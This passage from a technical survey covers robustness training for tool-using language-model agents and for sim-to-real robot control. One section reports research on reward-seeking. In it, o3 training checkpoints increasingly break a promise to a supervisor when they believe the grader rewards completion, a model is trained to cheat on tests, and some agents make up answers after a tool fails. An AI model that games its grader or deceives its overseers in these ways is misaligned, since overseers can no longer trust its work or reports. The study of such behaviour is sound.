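| Action drop | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Reward drop | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Transition drop | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

Perturbed training did not measurably reduce performance on clean tasks, and it cut the reward drop by about a quarter. It also cut the transition drop by about a quarter, although the model had never trained on a runtime error. Half as much perturbation produced nearly all of that effect.

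The action drop did not improve, even though six of the 16 training types targeted it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that telling apart tools with the same name depends more on the model's capacity than on its data. MUA-RL's largest model lost nothing in the action category, which fits this explanation, but LoopTool's model of the same size lost 12 points.

How much the training helps with unseen changes seems to depend on the change. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues trained only on observation and action types, and accuracy on the reward types rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size included reward types, accuracy reached 30.3%, so most of the improvement required training on the kind of change being tested.

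### Checking the explanation for the transfer

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain on runtime errors to more persistent retrying. Their failure counts allow a check. Six error types on 199 tasks make 1,194 trials per model, which divide as follows:

| Agent's response to the error | Clean data | All perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the right call | 386 | 492 |
| Makes a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
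| Makes no call | 380 | 240 |

With perturbed training, the agent gave up in 140 fewer trials, succeeded in 106 more, and made a wrong call in 34 more. It made a call in 80% of trials, up from 68%, and 52% of those calls were right, up from 47%. If the agent had retried more often but its calls had been no more accurate, successes would have risen by about 66. More retrying therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain in successes, and better calls account for the rest.

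The clean-trained model's failures also suggest that giving up was the main problem. It fails 36% of tasks without any injected error, which would make about 432 failures over six passes. Runtime errors raised the total to 808, an increase of 376, and in 380 trials the model made no call. (The scorer counts a call it cannot read as no call, so some of these may be formatting errors.)

The comparison with clean-trained ToolRL leaves out the model that both versions started from, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which recovered from 37% of runtime errors before any of this training. Clean reinforcement learning lowered that to 32%, and supervised training on the clean examples lowered it to 2%. Perturbed reinforcement learning raised it to 41%. About half of the 9-point gap between clean and perturbed reinforcement learning may therefore be an ability that clean training weakened and perturbed training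 preserved. A model trained only on tasks that go smoothly may become worse at handling those that don't. This would also help explain why training with altered names and descriptions, which contain no runtime errors, could affect recovery from them.

### Teaching an agent when to stop

Retrying is the wrong response to some errors. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that should sometimes refuse, using a 7-billion-parameter model in an artificial environment with location queries and calculations. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions.

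When a necessary tool failed permanently and no alternative existed, the supervised agent answered as if the error message were a normal result. The agent trained by reinforcement learning often remarked that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues think this happened because every training task had a solution, so the agent was never rewarded for declining to answer.

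Their remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, applies only to the supervised agent. It perturbs 30% of the examples in three ways:

- **Feedback:** a tool returns something unexpected in the middle of a task, such as a notice that another tool has replaced it, and the example shows how to recover.
- **Solvability:** a tool fails with no alternative, and the example ends in a refusal.
- **Names:** an automatic process rewrites tool names and documentation.

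The table shows the effect of the full recipe and of each perturbation alone. The first three columns give the change in accuracy, in points, from the unperturbed tests, and the last column gives how often the agent correctly refused.

| Training | Familiar tool whose description now forbids its use | Tool redirects the agent to another | Tools needed in reverse order | Refusals after a fatal error |
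|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Solvability only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on each perturbation mainly reduced the type of failure it resembled. Practice at recovering from odd feedback barely improved refusal, and the agent recovered little better after practice at refusing. Rewritten names had the broadest effect, since they also helped when the tools had to run in a new order. The near-perfect refusal rate is less impressive because training included fatal errors much like those in the test. However, the agent did not simply learn to refuse everything, since its accuracy on the solvable tests did not collapse.

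A combined recipe would need examples where the agent should stop and examples where it should keep trying. An agent trained as Lv and colleagues suggest might give up too soon after a temporary timeout, while the test by Zhou and colleagues penalises any agent that stops. The agent has to judge from the error message and the other available tools whether another attempt could succeed.

### Training with noisy users and tools

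The two recipes above edit fixed examples. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead perturbs the environment while the agent works through a whole conversation with a simulated user. The user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. Tools may fail, or return output that is cut off, wrong or padded with unnecessary text.

The NoisyAgent method makes 64 attempts at each task and adds noise to at most half of them. It compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so that an agent does not get a poor grade merely because its tools failed. Training begins without noise. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, the method makes noise more frequent and more severe. OpenAI trained its robot hand on a similar principle, widening the randomization ranges as the policy improved.

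The table gives average success rates over six kinds of task, including retail, airline and food-delivery requests. The baseline is the same learning algorithm trained without noise.

| Model | Test | Trained without noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Noisy | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Noisy | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 35.9% | 37.7% |

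The gains on noisy tests are modest but appear in all six kinds of task for both models. Several of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, and it divides noise into user noise and tool noise just as the training does, so it shows little about how the agent would handle unfamiliar disturbances. The smaller gains on clean tests are better evidence that the training did not just teach the agent to expect particular faults.

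Results depended heavily on the amount of noise in training. On food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 21.5% of noisy tests with the full method and 16.0% with no noise in training. With noise in every training attempt, it succeeded in 13.3%, compared with 11.8% before training, and it did about as badly on clean tests. Zhou and colleagues perturbed every example without this harm. One likely reason is that their altered tasks could still be answered correctly with a single call, whereas false or missing tool results can make a long conversation fail, leaving few successes to reinforce.

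On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 for the agent trained without noise, and wrote about twice as much text. Chen, Cai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it made fewer redundant calls and communicated more clearly. Perturbed training can evidently teach an agent either to retry or to make fewer tool calls, depending on which earns reward.

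### Why variety may favour seeking reward

The varied environments in all these methods are meant to favour strategies that work everywhere, such as reading a tool's description instead of trusting its name. Some researchers worry that they also favour an undesirable general strategy, which is to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

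Training on more varied mazes can correct a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding environments may not remove reward-seeking, however, because a reward-seeking policy behaves exactly as intended wherever the grader is correct, so training cannot penalise it there. It behaves differently from the intended policy only where the grader is flawed or absent.

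An online essay, *Physics of RL*, offers a toy model of how variety might promote the strategy. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s the average reward of such attempts, and ℓ the average reward of the others, which rely on "local" skills specific to one environment. The expected reward is

$$R=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell.$$

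The model writes p as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ of an underlying tendency z. The slope that drives z upwards is then

$$\frac{dR}{dz}=p(1-p)(s-\ell).$$

Reward-seeking grows only while it earns more reward than the local skill, and it grows slowly while it is rare. With s = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.2, the slope is 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. While reward-seeking is rare, nearly all attempts practise the local skill, so ℓ rises. If ℓ reaches s early enough, reward-seeking never becomes common.

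Adding environments can change whether reward-seeking or local skills develop faster. Suppose that what the model learns about reasoning towards reward in one environment carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength. In 101 similar environments, reward-seeking then grows 11 times as fast as in one. If local skills do not carry over at all, they improve no faster than before. With enough environments, reward-seeking therefore overtakes local skills, though it takes more environments if reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

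These conclusions rest on assumptions that the essay calls strong and unrealistic. Reward-seeking must begin with an advantage on average and must transfer at least as well as local skills. Practising one must also not improve the other, although a model that has worked out what a grader wants still needs the skill to produce it. One commenter on the essay objects that if reward-seeking depends on local skill, training may not reinforce both. Another points out that arithmetic also generalises well across tasks. Under the essay's mathematics, training favours any useful general habit, harmful or not.

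Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in December, makes the argument more formal. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

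With a fixed amount of computing, training on more environments leaves fewer attempts for each one. If 100,000 attempts cover 10 environments equally, a skill specific to one environment gets 10,000 attempts of practice. With 10,000 environments, it gets 10, but all 100,000 attempts can still train a strategy that applies everywhere. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts current training of tool-using agents at about a million environments and describes one recent run with more than 100 million attempts. A run with both figures would average about 100 attempts per environment.

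### Measurements during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training.

Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents rather than questioning the model directly, because a model may recognise a direct question as a test. In one experiment, one copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

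| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

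The same method gave a similar result on harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

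Reward-seeking increased with more training in this run, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare runs with different numbers of environments, so it is unclear whether variety caused the increase. They conjecture that following the grader spreads because it scores well in many environments. Flawed grading could also contribute. When they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

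It is also unknown whether training with broken tools or misleading names has this effect. Zhou and colleagues and Chen, Cai and colleagues report their agents' success rates, which a reward-seeker could match. *Physics of RL* proposes isolating the effect of variety by giving small language models a known initial tendency to seek reward, training them on environment sets of different sizes, and checking whether reward-seeking can take over from a weaker initial tendency in the larger sets.

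## Policies that infer their environment while acting

A policy that receives only the current observation must respond to it the same way in every environment. This is why, in the earlier load-carrying example, none of the three policies earned both the best return with a light load (100) and the best return with a heavy one (60). A robot that worked out its load in the first few steps and acted accordingly would come close to earning both. Its average return would approach 96, compared with 90 for policy A, and its largest regret would approach zero, so the choice between training objectives would hardly matter.

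### What recent movement reveals

The hopper's movement can reveal its torso mass, even though no sensor measures it. Suppose a horizontal push of 18 newtons acts on the torso alone. It accelerates a 6-kilogram torso at 3 metres per second squared and a 9-kilogram torso at 2. After one control step of 0.008 seconds, the two speeds differ by 0.008 metres per second, which sensor noise could easily hide. After 50 steps of pushing, they differ by 0.4 metres per second. The current speed also depends on how hard and how long the push was, so a policy needs a record of recent observations and actions to infer the mass.

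Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to use such a record. If $h_t$ contains the states and actions up to time t, the probability of each setting ξ is

$$p(\xi\mid h_t)\;\propto\;p(\xi)\prod_{k<t}P_\xi(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

Here p(ξ) is the training distribution. Settings that made the observed movements likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Training a neural network for the best average return favours actions that approximate the results of this calculation, although the network does not carry it out explicitly. The choice of training ranges still matters, because if p(ξ) is zero for a setting, its probability stays at zero however strong the evidence for it.

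### A memory inside the policy

One design gives the policy a memory and lets training determine what it stores. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new state and action. A separate branch of the network received the puck's target position, which carries no information about the dynamics. During training, the value function also received the simulator's true parameters. The deployed robot doesn't use the value function, so it doesn't need those parameters.

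On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded 89% of the time and the memoryless one 67%, but with so few trials, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two were equally good. A third policy, which received the last eight states and actions as extra inputs, nearly matched the recurrent policy in simulation (87% against 91%) but succeeded in only 70% of its 20 trials on the real arm. The recurrent policy also succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of chips stuck to the bottom of the puck.

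### Training with information the robot will lack

A recurrent policy must learn to control the robot and infer its environment at the same time, using only the reward. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) found this too hard for walking on rough ground. Their network, trained directly by reinforcement learning, failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time.

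One approach splits the problem between a teacher and a student. The teacher policy trains in simulation with exact information about the terrain and the robot's contact with it. The student learns to imitate the teacher using only a history of readings from sensors that the real robot has. Because the student never receives a description of the ground, it has to infer contact and slipping from the way the robot moves.

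Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made the inference a separate component. Rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, trains a controller for A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms, in two phases:

1. **The policy.** The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the environment: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy receives z, the current state and its previous action, and outputs a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
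2. **The adaptation module.** The real robot cannot measure the 17 numbers, so a second network estimates z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator provides the correct z, so supervised learning can minimise the squared error $\lVert\hat z-z\rVert^2$. The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. The training data therefore include stumbles as well as good walking.

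On the robot, the policy chooses an action 100 times per second. The adaptation module updates its estimate only about 10 times per second, so the policy uses the latest estimate available. Neither network's weights change while the robot runs.

The module predicts the eight compressed numbers because the policy does not need the exact physical parameters. Several combinations of parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movement, and the encoder can give them similar values of z. Kumar and colleagues tested the alternatives in simulation, with parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training:

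| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the correct z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization with no inference | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Optimising z from trial runs in the test environment | 41.7% |

RMA achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain over domain randomization. Estimating the physical parameters directly was worse than making no inference at all.

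Kumar and colleagues wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily plastic sheet, and it succeeded in 90% of runs. In the run they analysed, the estimate of z changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the robot recovered its gait, so the module was responding to the surface and not only to the stumble. The robot also carried payloads of up to 12 kilograms, although training had stopped at 6. With the module switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but did not move forward.

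### Adapting within a transformer's context

The Digit humanoid walks with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained it to read a history of observations and actions and output the next action. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. The walking controller adapts similarly, using its recent observations and actions instead of a prompt. It still learned partly by imitating a teacher and partly through reinforcement learning.

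The robot did not fall during a week of full-day outdoor tests, although a strong pull on a cable could still bring it down. It has no camera, so its feet sometimes caught on steps, which training had not included. On the next attempts, it lifted its legs higher and faster. On a downward slope it switched to small steps, and the network's internal activity formed separate clusters for flat and sloping ground. The clusters show that the network carries information about the terrain, but not that it uses this information to change the gait. Controlled comparisons, in which a longer history improved performance, provide better evidence. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) reports that a later transformer controller walked over four miles of hiking trails.

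### Merging the two phases

RMA's second phase depends on the policy and encoder from the first, so the engineer must decide which saved version to build on. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, remove this step by training everything together. Their method, SPARC, has an expert policy that receives the true environment parameters and an adapter policy that receives a history. Each update has three parts:

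1. Reinforcement learning improves the expert and its encoder.
2. Supervised learning moves the adapter's estimate towards the encoder's current output.
3. The adapter copies the rest of its network from the expert.

The adapter collects the experience, so training covers the situations its errors lead to. The adapter's target keeps changing because the encoder is still learning, but training can continue indefinitely without repeating a second phase.

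Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were, trained on the most ordinary 80%, and tested on the rest, which included a kart and a pickup truck. The table shows the percentage of these unfamiliar cars that completed a lap. The last column comes from the longer version, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), and compares results before and after a game update that changed the physics.

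| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya | Grand Valley, before → after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 | 93.2 → 74.8 |
| History as an extra input | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 94.2 → 72.8 |
| RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 | 95.2 → 81.6 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 | 98.1 → 97.1 |
| True car specifications | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 93.2 → 91.3 |

SPARC finished the most laps overall, but using history did not always help. RMA did worse than the memoryless policy on the Nürburgring, and the memoryless policy drove faster laps than SPARC at Catalunya. On two tracks, the policy given the true specifications finished fewer laps than the one given no information about the car. A likely reason is that a kart's specifications are far from those in training, so the policy has not learned to respond to them.

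The update is a useful test because the researchers did not design it. SPARC lost only 1 point, while the memoryless policy lost 18. But the policy with the true specifications lost 2 points, even though it had no history and no information about the new physics, and the policy with history as an extra input lost 21. A history was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coping with the update. The comparison has no error margins.

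In a more controlled experiment, the researchers varied one car's power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. Outside the training range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of settings, RMA in 99.2% and the memoryless policy in 98.8%. SPARC was also about 2% faster than the memoryless policy, relative to the game's built-in driver.

SPARC was also tested on three simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its average return in the unfamiliar winds was 10,018, compared with 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the memoryless policy. The hopper benefited much less. Its average return was 1,274 with the memoryless policy, 1,348 with SPARC and 1,710 with a policy that received the true wind speed. SPARC thus captured only about a sixth of the gain from knowing the wind, and its improvement was within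 the margin of error.

### A bound on the sim-to-real gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that a policy with memory can do well in the real world without real training data. In their basic setting, the simulator contains M environments with the same states and actions. The real world is one of them, but the policy is not told which. An episode lasts H steps, and the return is at most H. They assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the M environments. The sim-to-real gap is the best possible return in the real environment minus this policy's return there.

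All the bounds require that mistakes are reversible. From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other state in at most D steps on average. Omitting constants, the gap is then at most

| Further condition | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any two environments differ by at least δ in the outcome of some action | $\dfrac{DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$ |
| None | $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |

where S is the number of states. When the environments are clearly different, the policy can identify the right one early, and the gap grows only with the cube of log H. Without that condition it grows roughly as √H. An episode 100 times as long then has a gap about 10 times as large, so the average loss per step falls by a factor of 10. No policy can guarantee a better rate than √H in general.

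The proof first constructs a simple policy that gathers evidence about its environment and acts on it. Suppose the gap of this policy is at most C in every environment. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps over all M environments add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so the gap in the real environment is at most MC. The factor M arises because a bound on the average gap allows all of the trained policy's losses to fall in the real environment.

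The result depends on memory. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every step a lamp is lit. In one environment the left button turns the lamp on and the right button turns it off, and in the other the buttons are swapped. A policy that sees only whether the lamp is lit will, in at least one environment, keep it on for at most about half the steps, so its gap there is at least about H/2. A policy that also remembers its last press can find the correct button after one try and loses at most one point.

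With continuous parameters, there are infinitely many environments, and the bound requires returns to vary smoothly near the real environment. It also divides the main term by the probability that training draws an environment close to the real one. In the earlier example with eight parameters, this probability was 2.6 in a million, which would multiply the term by about 390,000.

The bounds are too loose to predict how a particular robot will perform. With M = 10, D = 10 and the omitted constant set to 1, the √H bound falls below H only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, which is more than four hours at 100 steps per second. The hopper also fails the first requirement, that mistakes be reversible, because its episode ends when it falls. Chen and colleagues show that when mistakes can't be reversed, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

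### When inference fails

**The environment lies outside the training range.** The A1 robot carried twice its maximum training payload, but other policies have not extrapolated so well. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (*GRAM*, 2024) trained a teacher-student policy for another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with up to 3 kilograms of added mass. With a payload of 9 kilograms, the policy failed all five attempts to walk six metres. The module that estimates z learns only from histories produced in training environments, so its estimate may not be useful when the robot moves in ways it did not during training.

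**The robot's behaviour does not reveal the parameter.** A robot standing still gets the same sensor readings on slippery and rough ground. The A1 robot's estimate changed only after its feet had started to slip, which was early enough for a robot that can recover from a slip but would be too late for one that falls immediately. Changes in two parameters can also cancel out. If a robot's torso is 50% heavier and its motors deliver 50% more force, it accelerates horizontally at the same rate as the original robot. Confusing the two robots is harmless when both need the same action, but the heavier one lands harder and may then need a different action.

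**Conditions change too quickly.** Just after a change, most of the history comes from the old environment. In Kumar and colleagues' simulated tests, the parameters had a 1% chance of changing at each step, so a 50-step window included a change about 40% of the time. RMA still came close to the policy given the correct z. Abrupt changes on real hardware did more harm. Many of the failures Queeney and colleagues recorded for their teacher-student policy happened when the robot first stepped onto foam or a slippery whiteboard. A shorter window drops data from the old surface sooner but contains less evidence. In SPARC's wind tests, a 50-step window gave the best results of the lengths tried.

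A policy may also fail to learn to use its history. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared recurrent and memoryless policies on a real robot arm, allowing only limited tuning for each task. With domain randomization, both succeeded in at least 99% of simulated reaching trials, but on the real arm the memoryless policy succeeded in 62% and the recurrent one in 14%. On a pushing task much like that of Peng and colleagues, both succeeded in 33% of trials. Training with random forces, a simpler method related to that of Cha and colleagues, raised the memoryless policy's success rate on pushing to 81%, but the recurrent policy's to only 38%.

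Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds left too little time for inference, and that more tuning might have helped. Peng and colleagues' simulated episodes lasted only about four seconds, so time alone probably does not explain the difference. A history also gives the policy more inputs that can differ between simulation and reality.

### A fallback for unfamiliar conditions

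Queeney and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a cautious mode for cases where the inference is unreliable. Its adaptation module produces eight estimates of z from the same history, each with a different random input. Training pushes the estimates to agree on familiar histories, so disagreement suggests that the robot is in unfamiliar conditions. If $\bar z$ is the average estimate and u is the total variance, the policy receives

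$$\hat z=(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}}+\alpha\,\bar z,\qquad \alpha=\exp\big(-\beta\max(u-u_0,0)\big).$$

The fixed value $z_{\text{rob}}$, a vector of zeros, selects the cautious mode. The threshold $u_0$ is set so that u stays below it 90% of the time in familiar environments. Below this threshold, α = 1 and the policy uses the average estimate unchanged. The constant β is set so that α falls to 0.01 at the level that u exceeds only 1% of the time.

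The policy learns both modes in the same training run. Some simulated robots receive the correct $z$ and train as in RMA, while others receive $z_{\text{rob}}$ and train against an adversary that pushes them. The robots switch groups between rounds, so a single episode can contain both kinds of experience.

The table gives simulated returns on a scale from 0 to 1 and the number of successes in 15 difficult trials on the real robot. Five trials were with the 9-kilogram payload, five were on a slippery surface, and five involved going from a ramp onto foam.

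| Policy | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 15 of 15 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 12 of 15 |
| Teacher-student only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 of 15 |
| GRAM without the fallback | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 | not tested |

GRAM lost little performance in familiar environments and matched adversarial training in very unfamiliar ones. However, most of its advantage over the teacher-student policy came from the mixed training, since removing the fallback lowered the return in very unfamiliar environments only from 0.58 to 0.55. The cautious mode also depends on the adversary it was trained against, and Queeney and colleagues warn that it may fail under extreme changes that do not resemble the adversary's pushes.

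Broader training worked better when the engineer could anticipate the change. When Queeney and colleagues extended the training range for added mass from 3 to 9 kilograms, the teacher-student policy did best with the 9-kilogram load in simulation. GRAM performed similarly because its estimates now agreed with one another, which kept it in its adaptive mode. The policy with only adversarial training was too cautious.

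## Correcting a frozen policy from outside

The policies in the previous section could adapt because they had trained in many versions of their environment. An engineer may have a policy that trained in only one version, and may not be free to change it. *Residual Control for Fast Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) gives safety, certification and limited computing power as reasons not to change a deployed policy's weights. A separate component can still adjust each action before it reaches the motors, or choose which of many stored behaviours the robot runs.

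### Cancelling the disturbance

If a load makes a robot accelerate too slowly, the simplest remedy is to push harder. L1 adaptive control, which engineers have already used in flight tests, calculates how much harder. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, added it to trained policies. The method needs equations for the nominal dynamics. If x is the robot's state and u the motor command, the nominal robot obeys the equation on the left and the changed robot obeys the one on the right:

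$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u,\qquad \dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+\sigma.$$

Here f describes how the robot moves without a command, and g describes what the command adds. The disturbance σ collects everything that the nominal equations leave out, such as a heavier load, a weaker motor or wind. The controller repeats three steps, hundreds of times per second:

1. **Predict.** It uses the nominal equations and its current estimate of σ to predict the state T seconds ahead.
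2. **Estimate.** It subtracts the measured state from the prediction to get the error $\tilde x$, and sets the new estimate to $\hat\sigma=-\frac{a}{e^{aT}-1}\tilde x$. The constant a pulls the prediction back towards the measurements. For small aT, the formula is close to $-\tilde x/T$.
3. **Cancel.** It works out which command would produce the part of $\hat\sigma$ that the motors can oppose, smooths the result with a filter, and subtracts it from the policy's command.

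Suppose the equations describe a 1-kilogram cart, but the real cart weighs 2 kilograms. The policy outputs a force of 4 newtons. The equations predict an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, but the cart accelerates at only 2. After 0.002 seconds, the predicted speed is 0.004 metres per second too high, so the controller estimates a disturbance of about −2 metres per second squared and adds force. The added force also has only half its expected effect, so the correction keeps growing until the total reaches 8 newtons. The cart then accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, as it would have in training.

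Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a real Pendubot, a machine with two rigid links and a motor at only one of its two joints. The policy must swing both links up and balance them. The six test conditions were the unmodified machine, a motor at half strength, added weights, two combinations of weak motor and added weights, and a rubber band pulling on the links. The table shows the number of conditions in which each policy succeeded. PILCO is an algorithm that learns a model of the dynamics from little data.

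| Policy | Alone | With L1 control |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SAC | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| SAC with domain randomization | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

L1 control helped the ordinary SAC policy as much as domain randomization did, without changing how the policy was trained. The two methods also complemented each other. With the motor at half strength and 450 grams added, SAC failed with either method alone but succeeded with both.

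### What the motors cannot cancel

The L1 controller can cancel only disturbances in directions where the motors can push, which control engineers call matched disturbances. A drone's propellers push along its vertical axis, so they can immediately compensate for a heavy package or a damaged propeller, but they can't directly oppose a sideways wind. The drone must tilt first, which the controller leaves to the policy. In simulated flights with two to five times the normal mass and inertia, the corrected drone stayed close to its ideal path. In wind, the correction helped but left a clear error.

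The same limit appeared in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. With L1 control, the policy still worked with a cart six times heavier than normal. It failed in two of ten random combinations of changes. Both included a large change in the pole's mass, and a force on the cart cannot fully cancel the effects of that change.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate shrinks towards zero as the interval T gets shorter, as long as the state and commands stay within fixed limits. The proof does not guarantee that the policy completes its task. Sensor noise limits how short T can be. With T = 0.002 seconds, a speed reading that is wrong by 0.01 metres per second creates a false disturbance of about 5 metres per second squared. The filter removes some of this noise but delays the correction.

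Each update takes only a few multiplications, so the method can run every 1 to 5 milliseconds. Its main drawback is that an engineer must work out the equations, which must describe smooth dynamics. The controller can also work poorly with a policy that already reacts strongly. On the real Pendubot, Cheng and colleagues had to slow the filter for the domain-randomized policy to avoid large vibrations. *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (2024) applies the technique to model-based reinforcement learning.

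### Learning a correction during the episode

Equations are hard to write for a walking robot, whose velocities jump each time a foot hits the ground. Jayasinghe and colleagues do without them and learn a correction from the robot's errors as it moves. At each step, the robot carries out

$$a_t=\pi(s_t)+u_t,\qquad \lVert u_t\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where π is the frozen policy and $u_t$ is the correction, usually called a residual. The method calculates it as follows:

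1. A fixed layer turns the robot's state and its reference movement into a large set of features.
2. Two running averages follow these features, one quickly and one slowly. The difference between them, $\phi_t$, is small in steady conditions and grows after a sudden change.
3. A matrix of weights W turns $\phi_t$ into a correction for each joint. The method then changes W in proportion to $e_t\phi_t^\top$, where $e_t$ measures how far each joint is from its reference position and speed.
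4. A gate scales the correction up when the robot's performance drops and down as it recovers. It also weakens any correction that opposes the policy's action.

The method needs a reference movement and a running measure of performance during deployment. It changes the correction's weights but not the policy's, and each step takes only a few matrix multiplications.

The limit ε is needed because a correction that is still being learned can be wrong. Suppose a robot's lean, in radians, follows $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the correction. The frozen policy alone removes a tenth of the lean at every step. A badly learned correction of $u_t=0.2x_t$ would make the lean grow by 10% per step until the robot fell. If $|u_t|$ cannot exceed 0.01, a lean that starts below 0.1 stays below 0.1, because the next value is at most 0.09 + 0.01. A higher limit would allow stronger corrections but also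 bigger mistakes.

The argument depends on the frozen policy still stabilising the robot after the change. Jayasinghe and colleagues state this assumption and restrict their claim to moderate changes. If the policy would make the changed robot fall, limiting the correction will not keep it upright.

### How quickly robots recover

In the simulated tests, the dynamics changed at step 500 of a 5,000-step episode and stayed changed. Recovery time is the number of steps until the smoothed reward regains half of what it lost. A value of 4,500 means the robot did not recover before the episode ended.

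| Robot | Change | Frozen policy | Frozen policy with residual | Domain-randomized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 (four legs) | 15% more mass | 1,950 | 168 | 3,334 |
| Go1 | 2.1 times the friction | 4,500 | 173 | 3,727 |
| Go1 | Motors at 76% strength | 4,500 | 3,962 | 3,778 |
| Cassie (two legs) | 15% more mass | 1,351 | 601 | 594 |
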